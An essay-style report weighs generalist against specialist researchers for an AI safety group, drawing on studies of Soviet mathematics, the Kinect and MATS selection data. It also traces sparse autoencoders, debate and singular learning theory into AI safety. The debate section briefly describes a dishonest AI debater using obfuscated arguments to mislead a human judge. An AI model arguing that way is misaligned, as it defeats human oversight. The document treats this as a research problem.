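*Co-leading Teams Drive Scientific Novelty in Large-scale Research Infrastructures* examined another kind of mixed team, made up of visiting and staff scientists at facilities such as particle accelerators and powerful X-ray sources. The visitors bring research questions, and the staff know what the machines can do. The study covered 273,109 papers from 76 facilities and used a machine-learning classifier to estimate who had led each project.

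After controls, 37.9% of papers led jointly by visitors and staff had tail novelty, compared with 35.8% of papers by visitors alone and 35.9% of papers that staff coauthored but did not help to lead. Jointly led papers were still more likely to have tail novelty when the researchers compared teams within the same facility.

They also reported that novelty was highest when staff made up about 46% of the team. That result is less certain because the curve was no longer statistically significant in the comparison within facilities.

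Whether visitors had worked with the staff before also mattered. For those who hadn't, adding staff as coauthors was associated with about 20% more novel papers, whether or not the staff helped to lead. Among visitors who had already worked with the staff, joint leadership was associated with only about 4% more, and a supporting role with no gain. These returning visitors may already have learned what the staff could teach them, but they may also be continuing an established line of work.

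This adds little to the case for teams from different fields, because a visitor and a staff member may both be physicists. The study also measured unusual journal pairs, not the importance of the results, and staff may raise the novelty score just by citing papers about their instruments. If the finding carries over to other mixed teams, the safety group should involve a psychiatrist in choosing the question and designing the study, instead of asking for advice after Ana has settled both.

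## Generalist and specialist mathematicians after the Soviet collapse

Most comparisons of generalists with specialists can't separate the effect of breadth from the effect of talent. Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili (2019), in *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, partly addressed this problem by following mathematicians through the collapse of the Soviet Union, an event none of them controlled. The collapse brought a large body of little-known research to the rest of the world, and some areas of mathematics gained far more from it than others. Specialists then outperformed generalists in the areas that gained most, while generalists did better elsewhere.

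The collapse changed the conditions in which generalists and specialists worked, but it didn't determine who was which. The study is therefore evidence about when breadth is more valuable, not whether it is more valuable overall.

### Hidden results in some areas of mathematics

Mathematics attracted talented people in the Soviet Union because it was unusually free of politics and offered status and good pay. But with few exceptions, the government did not let mathematicians publish abroad, read foreign work or travel to conferences in the West. *Selling the Stock, Not the Cream* (2026) argues that this isolation left Soviet science behind in several fields but led to original methods in others, including mathematics.

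The Soviet lead varied by subfield, partly because bright students went where the best teachers were. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013), in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, give the example of N. N. Luzin, who worked on the theory of functions and trained generations of eminent mathematicians in Moscow. Algebraic geometry had few mentors of that standing. The 2019 study used a ranking of Soviet contributions to 33 subfields, in which integral equations, Fourier analysis and partial differential equations take the top three places and algebraic geometry comes 25th.

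Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, described the effect to the *New York Times* in 1990. For 20 years he had been stuck on a problem about how ordered sets become disordered, and nobody he asked in America could help. Then a Soviet mathematician told him that colleagues in the Soviet Union had done a lot of work on such problems.

Agrawal and colleagues used the Soviet collapse to test Jones's theory that researchers specialise more and work in larger teams as knowledge accumulates. In subfields with a large Soviet contribution, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.34 in the two decades before 1990 to 1.78 in the two decades after, while in other subfields it rose from 1.26 to 1.55. After controls, the increase was about 8% greater where the Soviet contribution was large, and researchers in those subfields also became more specialised. This is some of the best evidence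 for Jones's theory, but it doesn't show whether the people who specialised did better work.

### Sorting the mathematicians

To find that out, Teodoridis and colleagues took non-Soviet mathematicians who had published at least four papers in theoretical mathematics between 1980 and 1989. They measured each person's breadth during that period as

diversification = 1 − √(Σ *sₖ*²)

where *sₖ* is the share of the person's papers in subfield *k*. Someone who published in only one subfield scores 0, and someone who divided their papers evenly between two scores 0.29. The researchers defined specialists as people who scored 0 and generalists as the top 10%, who scored above 0.290. They dropped everyone in between, which left about 6,300 mathematicians, with nearly two specialists for every generalist.

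An even split between Fourier analysis and partial differential equations was therefore just enough to make someone a generalist, although both subjects belong to the same branch of mathematics. Ben's three unrelated fields make him far broader than that. For the AI safety group, the study is closer to comparing someone who works on one area of machine learning with someone who works on two.

Teodoridis and colleagues then scored how far the Soviet research affected each person's subjects:

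exposure = Σ *sₖ* / *rₖ*

Here *rₖ* is the subfield's rank for Soviet contributions. A mathematician who worked only on integral equations scores 1. One who split her papers between partial differential equations (third) and algebraic geometry (25th) scores 0.19. The researchers treated the mathematicians with the top 10% of scores as working in fast-moving areas and the rest as working in slow-moving ones.

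### Output after 1990

Teodoridis and colleagues followed the same people from 1980 to 2000 and compared each person's yearly output before and after the collapse. They compared the change for specialists with the change for generalists, separately in fast-moving and slow-moving areas. To account for quality, they also counted each paper as one plus its number of citations by 2014.

The table, calculated from their estimates, shows how each group's output changed relative to its earlier output, with the change for generalists in slow-moving areas set at 100. The last column uses only pairs of specialists and generalists with similar records before the collapse.

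| Group | Papers | Papers weighted by citations | Weighted papers, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalists, slow-moving areas | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Specialists, slow-moving areas | 92 | 78 | 79 |
| Generalists, fast-moving areas | 77 | 64 | 54 |
| Specialists, fast-moving areas | 97 | 90 | 93 |

Specialists' citation-weighted output fell by 22% relative to generalists' in slow-moving areas and rose by about 42% in fast-moving ones. The study's main estimate is 83% because it is the gain in fast-moving areas relative to the loss in slow-moving ones (1.42 / 0.776 = 1.83). The 42% is more relevant to an employer in a fast-moving field because it compares specialists and generalists in the same kind of area. Both estimates are imprecise, and the standard error of the main one implies a range from about 23% to 174%.

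In fast-moving areas, most of the gap between generalists and specialists came from generalists' losses. Generalists there produced over a third less citation-weighted work than generalists in slow-moving areas, while specialists produced 16% more than specialists in slow-moving areas. In the plain count of papers, the specialists' gain was about 5%, too small to distinguish from zero. The evidence that breadth became a disadvantage is therefore stronger than the evidence that specialists did better.

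Generalists had better records before the collapse. From 1980 to 1988 they averaged 0.56 papers in the top 5% by citations, compared with 0.36 for specialists. Teodoridis and colleagues therefore matched 2,038 specialists with 2,038 generalists who had started publishing at a similar time and had similar numbers of papers and citations. Among these pairs, specialists in fast-moving areas gained about 71% relative to generalists. That figure is more relevant to a group choosing between two candidates with equally good records. Papers in the top 5% followed the same pattern as overall output, although the average mathematician wrote only about one such paper in 21 years.

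The gap had not begun to open before the collapse, so specialists in those areas were not already improving faster. The results also held when the researchers changed the minimum number of papers, used a looser definition of generalists and specialists, or replaced the categories with continuous scores.

The ranking of subfields is less reliable. Agrawal and colleagues, citing earlier work, say Soviet mathematicians were much less advanced in sequences and series, but the 2019 study ranks that subject fourth for Soviet contributions. Dividing by rank also makes integral equations count twice as much as Fourier analysis, whatever the real difference between them. Random errors of this kind would usually hide a contrast between fast-moving and slow-moving areas rather than create one.

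### Why breadth might become costly

To explain their results, Teodoridis and colleagues argue that researchers can find new combinations either by bringing in ideas from another area or by using new results from their own. In a slow-moving area, specialists gradually use up the promising combinations and may also become set in their ways. The study cites a 1942 experiment in which Abraham Luchins gave people a series of puzzles about measuring water with jugs, all solvable by one method. He then gave them puzzles that also had a much simpler solution. None of those who had done the full series found the simpler solution, compared with over 60% of those he had warned to be careful.

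In a fast-moving area, specialists regularly get new results to work with, and they know the open problems well enough to see which ones those results might solve. Generalists have to keep up with several literatures at once.

Collaboration may have widened the gap. The study estimates that, relative to generalists, specialists' number of collaborators rose by about 37% in fast-moving areas and fell by about 10% in slow-moving ones. Teodoridis and colleagues take this as a sign that mathematicians sought out whichever kind of colleague was more useful at the time. But specialists may have attracted more collaborators because their work was already going well, so we can't tell from these figures how much collaboration contributed to their success.

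### Émigrés and other explanations

Generalists in the affected areas may have done badly because they lost jobs to émigrés, and not because they struggled to keep up with new results. Over 1,000 mathematicians left the Soviet Union as its research became available elsewhere, and about 30% of them settled in the United States, according to NBER's summary of Borjas and Doran (2012). *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, the study itself, found that Americans whose work overlapped with the émigrés' became less productive and less likely to write outstanding papers.

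Competition alone would probably have hurt specialists more, since all their work was in one affected area. Teodoridis and colleagues also repeated the analysis for mathematicians in Japan, which had no documented immigration of Soviet mathematicians, and found the same pattern. This is good evidence that competition for local jobs wasn't the main cause, but it doesn't rule out competition for space in journals, which is international.

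The American losses are harder to reconcile with the 16% gain for specialists. Teodoridis and colleagues studied mathematicians worldwide, so the gain may come mainly from countries that received the new ideas but few of the Soviet mathematicians. If so, specialists benefit less from new knowledge when rival experts arrive with it.

Specialists may also have gained more because all of their papers were in the affected area, while a generalist might have had half of hers elsewhere. That difference could not explain why generalists in fast-moving areas did worse than generalists in slow-moving ones.

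More troublingly, some generalists may have left theoretical mathematics. The study counted only papers in that field, so a generalist who responded to the Soviet results by moving into applied mathematics would seem to have become less productive. Generalists may find such moves easier than specialists do. The researchers found no significant change in how widely individuals spread their work, but they measured this only within theoretical mathematics.

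### Researchers who took up the Kinect

Microsoft released the Kinect for its Xbox games console in November 2010. Hackers soon made it work with ordinary computers, which gave researchers a cheap way to track movement. Fortune's *Stop underestimating the role of generalists in innovation* (2021) describes roboticists who used it to help robots cross difficult ground and archaeologists who used it to build three-dimensional models of historical sites for people to explore.

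In *Jack of all trades and master of knowledge*, Nagle and Teodoridis (2020) found that diversified researchers made better use of the device than specialised ones of similar ability.

Researchers matched on ability can still differ in other ways. Nagle and Teodoridis also found that researchers with more intellectual freedom were more likely to diversify successfully. Freedom to choose projects would help anyone try an unfamiliar device, so it could explain part of the diversified researchers' advantage.

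This result does not necessarily contradict the seemingly opposite one from mathematics, even though the Kinect also brought sudden change, because the specialists in the two studies were in different positions. A specialist in Fourier analysis was already an expert in the subject that the Soviet results advanced. The Kinect study left out people who already worked on motion sensing, so it compared two kinds of outsider. It does not show that a generalist would have used the sensor better than a motion-sensing expert.

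The new knowledge also came in different forms. Mathematicians had to understand a Soviet theorem to use it, whereas much of the expertise needed to track movement was built into the Kinect, so the difficulty was more in finding uses for it. A related study by Teodoridis, *Understanding Team Knowledge Production* (2018), found that the fall in cost reduced the need for motion-sensing specialists on teams and helped specialists from other areas take part by working with generalists. Breadth was useful in the Kinect case partly because other people had already done the specialist work.

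The two studies therefore describe different tasks. Specialists were better at building on new results from their own subject, and generalists were better at bringing in a tool from elsewhere. No study has compared the same people on both tasks, so this explanation is untested.

Evidence from firms is similar. *Knowledge catalysts* (2024) used changes in American state tax credits to study inventors whose employers had hired someone with new knowledge. Firms with more generalists among their existing inventors made more use of what the new person knew, especially in areas where the firm had no experience. If the AI safety group hires a psychiatrist, a generalist already on staff may be the one who uses her knowledge.

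### The pace and source of new knowledge

An employer needs to know how fast the field is moving before applying either finding. Publication counts are a poor guide, because a field can produce thousands of papers that nobody can build on. The Soviet results mattered because they gave mathematicians new material to work with, most of it already proved. Melero and Palomeras argue that generalist inventors are especially valuable when it is uncertain which methods work, which is different from a field changing fast.

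It also matters whether the change extends specialists' knowledge or replaces it. Teodoridis and colleagues warn that their result may not hold when a discovery overturns the foundations of a field. Deep learning may have partly done so in machine learning, since Bao and colleagues found that researchers there who stayed close to their old topics lost citations.

Generalists may not always fall behind. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) found that scientists tend to keep citing work they encountered early in their careers, while generalists keep updating their sources. Citing recent work is easier than mastering it, but the finding suggests that a specialist's knowledge can become dated even if she stays in her field.

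The employer must then ask where the useful knowledge is coming from. Suppose machine learning researchers publish results on how neural networks store information, and the safety group wants to use them to detect hidden abilities. Ana is better placed to follow that work than someone who divides his time between three subjects. But if the most useful advance is a new interview psychiatrists have developed for detecting faked symptoms, her ten years with neural networks won't help her hear about it, and Ben may be more likely to notice it and see how to adapt it. A group can face both situations in the same year, so the answer may differ from project to project even if AI safety as a whole is moving fast.

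## Ideas that AI safety research took from other fields

Some of the best-known methods in AI safety came from other fields. Researchers took sparse coding from the neuroscience of vision, debate from complexity theory, and a way of studying training from a branch of statistics that uses algebraic geometry. Each idea was already well developed, and someone with serious training in the original field helped bring it to AI safety. But people remember the borrowed ideas that caught on, so these examples can't show how often borrowing works.

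### Sparse coding

Many cells in the first visual area of the cortex respond to edges at a particular place, angle and scale. In 1996, two researchers at Cornell's psychology department, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tested whether efficient coding could explain this. Their program rebuilt small patches of nature photographs by adding up patterns from a set that it learned. It minimised

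cost = Σ (*I* − Σ *aᵢφᵢ*)² + *λ* Σ *S*(*aᵢ*/*σ*)

where *I* is the brightness at each point, *φᵢ* is a pattern, *aᵢ* is how strongly the patch uses it, and *σ* is a scaling constant. The first term is the error in the rebuilt patch. The second, weighted by *λ*, penalises codes that spread activity over many patterns. Nobody told the program about edges, but after about 400,000 patches its patterns closely resembled the ones those cells respond to. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, went on to study codes with more patterns than the data has dimensions, which is the form that AI researchers later needed.

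Language models pose a similar problem because their individual neurons are hard to interpret. In one small model, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each feature. If only a few features are active at once, sparse coding might separate them. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network designed to do this. It converts a model's internal activity into a much longer list of numbers, mostly zeros, and then rebuilds the original activity from that list.

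Researchers brought the idea to language models by several routes. By 2017, they had applied sparse autoencoders to word meanings. Olshausen later worked with machine learning researchers on *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which applied sparse coding to a larger model, the early language model BERT. One of the patterns it found distinguished "left" as a verb from its other uses slightly better than a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech.

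AI safety researchers took up the method in 2022 with Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge. They cited the 1996 paper, made artificial data from known features, and were surprised to find that a simple sparse autoencoder could recover those features. Their results on a real language model were less clear.

They thanked Trenton Bricken, among others, for comments. His career resembles the popular picture of a generalist. According to *Trenton Bricken CV*, he designed his own undergraduate degree in biological and artificial intelligence, worked on gene editing, viral genes and vaccine design, and then began a PhD comparing deep learning with the brain. In September 2022 he went to work with Olshausen at Berkeley's Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience. Four months later he joined the AI company Anthropic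 to apply sparse coding to superposition.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) split the activity of 512 neurons into thousands of features, including ones for Arabic script and DNA sequences. They credited Sharkey's team with concentrating on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic still treated them as one option among several. In his doctoral thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, Bricken (2025) wrote that the method builds directly on research into how the brain represents images.

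### Disappointment with sparse autoencoders

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that included Neel Nanda, tested whether sparse autoencoders helped detect harmful requests from a model's internal activity. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples, was nearly perfect, even on requests disguised in ways it had not seen. Classifiers using about 20 sparse autoencoder features fitted the original data but did distinctly worse on the new disguises. The team stopped prioritising basic research on sparse autoencoders and suspected that the field had over-invested in them, though they still found them useful for spotting flaws in data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also found that simpler methods could match the apparent successes of sparse autoencoders.

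*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on the early results with artificial data. Sharkey's team had used two features per dimension, whereas Korznikov and colleagues used 32, which is closer to how researchers use the method. When some features were much rarer than others, three of the four designs they tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. On real language models, autoencoders with partly random components scored almost as well as fully trained ones (for interpretability, 0.87 compared with 0.90). In one of these versions, training could still turn each random direction by up to 37 degrees, so some learning was possible. The similar scores are better evidence that the usual tests are too easy than that the features are meaningless.

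Supporters of sparse autoencoders have replied to the criticism. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) found that sparse autoencoders with better-labelled features could steer a model's behaviour about as well as a standard fine-tuning method. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies and traced much of the disagreement to differences in tasks and in the methods used for comparison. Lamsiyah and colleagues also point out that a feature can be useful for controlling a model even if it doesn't correspond to how the model normally works. Sparse autoencoders remain useful for exploration but have not provided the reliable map of a model's concepts that many researchers hoped for.

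In *Methodological disaster zone*, an annotated song from 2026, Chris Potts of Stanford recalls that from about May 2024 to March 2025 people treated sparse autoencoders as if they were the whole of interpretability. He objected in August 2024 that the method had no record of success to justify this, and he thinks such criticism had little influence until insiders joined in. Potts isn't a neutral witness, because he helped to create a benchmark on which the method did badly. But if he is right, citation counts from those months would reflect fashion as much as discovery.

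### Interactive proofs and debate

In an interactive proof, a verifier with too little computing power to solve a problem alone questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. The verifier can ask questions that a lying prover is very unlikely to answer consistently. Adi Shamir proved in a 1992 paper that this works for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

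People may soon be in the verifier's position, having to judge AI work they can't check in full. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. Suppose one system claims that a 1,000-page safety analysis contains no serious error and the other disagrees. The second system says which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and after ten rounds the judge has to read only one page. Irving and his coauthors proved that, with ideal debaters, a limited judge could settle much harder problems this way than by checking an answer directly.

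Christiano had trained in theoretical computer science and Amodei in physics and neuroscience, while Irving had worked on computer graphics before machine learning. The team already had expertise in complexity theory, so nobody had to recruit an outside expert and explain the problem.

The original proposal had two weaknesses. First, it assumed debaters had unlimited computing power, as *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) notes. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras later designed "doubly-efficient" debates to remove that assumption. Second, a dishonest debater can make an obfuscated argument, breaking a false claim into so many steps that an honest opponent knows something is wrong but can't find the faulty step.

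*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a way round this. One debater, Alice, breaks her claim into steps, and the other, Bob, only has to estimate the probability that each step is true. Alice then picks an estimate and argues that it is too high or too low. Bob can doubt the conclusion without finding the faulty step. If an argument has 100 independent steps and he gives each a 99% chance of being true, the whole argument has only a 37% chance. Alice still loses if she is dishonest, but even when she is honest, she may fail to establish a true claim if her argument depends on very small differences in probability.

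This work is still active and close to its origins in complexity theory. *How to Avoid Debate* replaces the two debaters with a single prover, returning to the older form of interactive proof. A grant held by the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson supported *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), which introduces another new protocol. These results are theorems about what debaters could achieve if they played well. Experiments would have to test whether training produces such debaters and whether tired or biased people judge them correctly.

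### Singular learning theory

Many settings of a neural network's weights can produce exactly the same behaviour. For example, a network that multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3 gives the same output as one that multiplies by 1 and then by 6. Standard statistical theory assumes this doesn't happen. Sumio Watanabe used algebraic geometry to build a theory for models where it does, which he set out in a 2009 book. The theory's central quantity is the learning coefficient, *λ*, which is low when many nearby settings work almost equally well. In the standard theory, *λ* would be half the number of weights, but in a neural network it is usually lower.

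Given *n* training examples, the theory favours the solution with the lowest value of

*nL* + *λ* log *n*

where *L* is the average error per example. Suppose a simple solution has a *λ* of 10 and a complex one has a *λ* of 15 but makes 0.0001 less error on each example. With 100,000 examples, the complex solution saves 10 on the first term and costs 58 more on the second, so the simple one wins. With a million examples it saves 100 and costs 69 more, so the complex one wins. A learner may therefore switch abruptly from one solution to another, and AI safety researchers would like to detect such switches in case one of them brings a dangerous ability.

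*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) recounts that Wei and colleagues argued in 2022 that the theory could serve as a framework for deep learning. In 2023, Chen and colleagues applied it to networks during training. Susan Wei, a statistician, and Daniel Murfet, an algebraic geometer, worked on both projects. Murfet already knew the mathematics he needed when he changed subject.

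The approach is now established in the field. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists developmental interpretability, the study of how models learn, as one of six main directions in research on the inner workings of AI. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) tested the learning coefficient on networks that first memorise their examples and much later learn the general rule. Changes in the coefficient tracked when the networks began to generalise. *Patterning* (2026) uses singular learning theory to connect training data with the structures that form inside a network.

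However, Watanabe's theory describes an idealised learner that weighs all possible settings, whereas developers train real networks by small successive adjustments. The evidence that the theory applies to real networks is mainly experimental. Exact results are also hard to obtain, even for small networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) reports that an earlier upper limit was sometimes far from the known value. Researchers can track a change they already know about more easily than they can warn of one they don't.

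### Mature ideas and the people who brought them

| Idea | Published | Taken up for AI safety | Gap | Who brought it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding | 1996 | 2022 | 26 years | A team of three at Conjecture, then a team of 24 at Anthropic that included a generalist trained in neuroscience |
| Interactive proofs | 1992 | 2018 | 26 years | A mixed team of three, one trained in theoretical computer science |
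| Singular learning theory | 2009 | 2023 | 14 years | Specialists in mathematics and statistics who turned to neural networks |

These gaps are much longer than the few years that Wang and colleagues found highly novel papers took to overtake others in citations, but they are a different kind of delay. Neuroscientists already knew Olshausen and Field's work well, but it couldn't be applied to language models until those models existed. An employer can't shorten this kind of delay by hiring a generalist, though a generalist may notice sooner when an old idea becomes useful.

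The histories fit the finding by Nee and colleagues that depth matters more than breadth. Bricken had moved between several fields, but by the time he reached Anthropic he had written two conference papers on sparse memory and was finishing a third on sparse coding. His work on gene editing and vaccine design had no obvious influence on the result. Ben would resemble Bricken if he had spent years on a method that the safety group needs, but three unrelated publications would not be enough.

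They also suggest why changing fields can go well despite the pivot penalty. Murfet brought mathematics he already knew to a new audience, and moves like this seemed to explain the outsider advantage in Shi and Evans's data.

Sparse autoencoders fit other parts of the large-scale evidence less well. Later analyses found that the average difference between small and large teams was tiny. One example doesn't change that, even though a team of three began the safety work on sparse autoencoders and a team of 24 developed it, much as Wu and colleagues' original claim about team size would lead us to expect. The combination also wasn't strictly new, because others had already used sparse coding on language.

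A database of journal articles would also miss this work, because Sharkey's team published on an online forum and Anthropic published on its own website. Studies that use such databases may therefore provide little evidence about how ideas spread in AI safety.

### Imports that left no trace

Histories of ideas that caught on in AI safety don't show how often such imports succeed, because they leave out the failed attempts. If three ideas caught on, the success rate would be 10% if researchers had tried 30, but 0.1% if they had tried 3,000. Any comparison of people has the same problem. A generalist helped to bring in sparse coding, but we can't tell whether generalists or specialists succeed more often without knowing how many of each tried to import something.

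Biographies make this worse because people interpret them in light of what happened later. Bricken's months with Olshausen at Berkeley look decisive now that sparse autoencoders are famous. If he had become known for designing vaccines instead, the same CV would seem to lead to that work, and those months would look like a detour.

A well-known idea is also not necessarily useful. Sparse autoencoders are on the list because hundreds of people worked on them, and they would be there even if Smith and colleagues' doubts proved entirely justified.

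A fairer test would start with attempts to apply ideas from other fields to AI safety. A funder could take every such proposal it received in one year, including the ones it rejected, and record what each applicant had worked on before. Five or ten years later, specialists who didn't know the applicants' backgrounds could judge what had come of each idea.

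## Hiring broad or narrow researchers in AI safety

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) already has the records for such a test. Its Alignment Project funds researchers from many disciplines to work on making AI systems do what people intend. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, of which AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. It will take years to learn which projects succeeded and what became of the rejected ideas. Until then, an AI safety group with one post to fill can look at what other employers want and how trainees perform, then decide how much weight to give studies of science as a whole.

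### What employers ask for

Employers mostly describe what a recruit should be able to do, not how many fields the recruit should know. According to Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world*, about half of its technical staff had no prior experience of machine learning, and its engineers and researchers both do a lot of research and engineering. In an advert for its Alignment Science team, Anthropic seeks people who could call themselves "both a scientist and an engineer". At MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, the mentors from the research lab Transluce want strong software engineers or researchers who can work quickly, and treat machine learning experience as a bonus.

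These employers want people with a range of skills, whereas most citation studies measured the range of fields. Ana could design experiments and write reliable code without ever having worked outside neural networks. Anthropic's figure shows that the company often hires people who have to change fields, but it doesn't show a preference for generalists, because a recruit with no machine learning experience may be a physicist who has only ever done physics.

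Job adverts show a similar demand for combined skills. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* analysed three years of adverts, up to March 2026, from the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Research skills appeared in 43% of them. Policy skills also appeared in 26% of those research adverts, and software engineering in 23%. Research skills appeared in 86% of university adverts and 54% of UK AISI's, but only 37% of those from AI companies, which asked more often for information security. The board labels each advert with only its main skills, and employers fill many posts without advertising.

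In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of AI safety organisations said they struggled to find chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who understand AI. The survey concluded that newcomers often don't need ten years' experience or a niche set of skills. But it contains little about research posts, and several respondents who said a short course could be enough preparation made an exception for those posts.

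In 23 interviews John Teichman conducted for MATS in late 2025, hiring managers, research leads and funders described a shortage of senior people to supervise promising juniors. Organisations therefore look for recruits who can choose good questions and work with little help. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports the same preference for people who can lead work independently, whether they have shown they can do so over many years or in a few impressive projects.

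The interviewees learned more about a candidate from having worked with them, or from a trusted colleague's recommendation, than from credentials, interviews or even publications. This could hurt newcomers from other fields, however good their work, because few people in AI safety will know them. A letter from someone in the new field might help, as it seemed to for PhD applicants who were changing discipline. MATS has an interest in this finding, since fellowships like its own provide the experience and recommendations that employers say they want.

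MATS had done similar interviews in 2024. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* sorted researchers into Iterators, who run experiments on existing research agendas; Connectors, who start new agendas; and Amplifiers, who manage and support other people's research. Large AI companies and small safety organisations mainly wanted Iterators. Organisations still wanted Iterators in late 2025, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments. When a reader asked whether the 2024 findings had held up, Teichman said MATS had not formally checked.

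### Applications and later ratings at MATS

Competition for training places is intense. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many AI safety fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, but projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete a fellowship in 2026. MATS received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 cohort and made about 120 offers.

*MATS fellow selection* (2026) examines how well MATS chose its fellows. The analysis is unsigned, doesn't appear on MATS's own website and seems to be partly the work of an AI system, so all its results need some caution. For experimental research, MATS gave each applicant an overall score, half of which came from research skills. It multiplied the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant, 0.85 if it came from an adjacent area and 0.60 if it came from a distant one. If an applicant scored 8 out of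 10 for research in a distant area, such as insect behaviour, the discount would reduce this to 4.8 and lower their overall score by 1.6 points out of 10.

One part of the analysis, *Are the composite weights right?*, tested whether other discounts would better predict which applicants the mentors ranked as people they wanted. None was noticeably better. But the test only tried multipliers for distant experience between 0.4 and 0.7, so it never removed the discount entirely. It also measures only mentors' preferences, and mentors may undervalue distant experience.

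Skill in machine learning engineering did not help predict the mentors' choices once the analysis accounted for other scores. This could be true even if the skill is useful, because most people in the comparison had passed a screen based on the same scores, and anyone who passed while weak at machine learning engineering was probably strong at something else.

Mentors in different areas also wanted different skills. The table, from *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, shows how strongly each score predicted that at least one mentor in the area would rank an applicant. Higher numbers mean a stronger preference.

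| Area | Relevant research skills | Machine learning engineering | Software engineering | Mathematics | Soft skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 1.16 | 0.21 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.14 | −0.11 | −0.43 |
| Control and oversight of AI | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.46 |

In interpretability, applicants whose mathematics score was one standard deviation higher had about three times the odds of being ranked by a mentor. In control and oversight, mathematics scores made little difference, and software engineering and soft skills mattered more. Mentors in each area ranked only 41 to 60 applicants, so the smaller effects could easily be due to chance. Still, a single measure of a good candidate is unlikely to suit every project.

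Applications were a poor guide to how MATS fellows performed. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared applications with mentors' later ratings in three earlier cohorts. The information in the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. If application scores and ratings both follow a bell curve, then of any two fellows, the one with the better application would have the higher rating between 59% and 70% of the time. These figures overstate how well applications predict ratings, because the weights given to the application information were set using the same ratings. But the analysis covers only people whom MATS accepted, and applications are probably better at separating strong candidates from weak ones than at ranking the strong.

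Tests were of limited help in choosing researchers. Scores on a coding test predicted who got into MATS but had almost no relationship with mentors' ratings. According to *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, applicants' overall scores also did not predict their results on a take-home exercise designed by Anthropic, although only 87 people took it and MATS had already selected them heavily. *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* examines the effect of adding a test of research taste, the ability to recognise promising questions. With the test included, an applicant whom mentors ranked had about a 68% chance of scoring above one they didn't rank, up from about 63%, but the data are also compatible with no gain.

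None of these figures compares broad fellows with narrow ones, but they suggest that the number of fields on a CV is unlikely to help the safety group much in deciding whom to hire.

### The case for each kind of hire

The shortage of supervisors is a strong practical reason to hire a specialist. Ana could start on a machine learning project at once, and she would know which methods had already failed. Teodoridis and colleagues' study of mathematicians best supports hiring her. It found that specialists' output rose by about 42% relative to generalists' in the areas that gained most from Soviet research. AI safety resembles those areas if its new results mostly add to what machine learning researchers already know.

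The pivot penalty is evidence for the same conclusion, and it was measured across far more papers. Dashun Wang, who helped measure it, suggests in Musser's *Risky Business* (2026) that the penalty has grown because researchers have become more specialised.

A generalist is most valuable to a group that can't predict what knowledge it will need. The best evidence for this is Nagle and Teodoridis's finding that diversified researchers made better use of the Kinect. AI safety has also gained from outside ideas such as sparse coding, though the people who introduced it had to understand it far better than Kinect users had to understand motion sensing. In Musser's article, the evolutionary biologist Brandon Ogbunu makes the bolder claim that all foundational work comes from people who change field. His examples include *The Origin of Species*, but like most such lists, his omits the changes of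 field that produced no foundational work.

The third option is to combine specialists with one person who can connect them, which is roughly how the Alignment Project works. One of its grants went to a group that includes Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, economists who study how rules and information affect people's incentives. They will apply that work to controlling AI systems. UK AISI staff helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans, and the institute can also provide grant holders with an alignment researcher to discuss ideas with. The economists don't have to become experts in AI safety before contributing to it.

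*Knowledge catalysts* offers the closest support for this arrangement. It found that firms with more generalists among their inventors made better use of a new colleague's knowledge. Melero and Palomeras's patent study also suggests that mixing specialists isn't enough, because a team's variety made no clear difference once the study accounted for how broad its individual members were.

The connecting person is hard to find, because they have to understand both the specialists' methods and the safety problem. Such people are probably the senior researchers who employers say are scarce. MATS's Connectors may not be suitable, since someone can start a new line of research without being good at working between fields. A group with only one post to fill can use this arrangement if it already employs specialists, or if it hires the connecting person and finds specialists through grants and collaborations.

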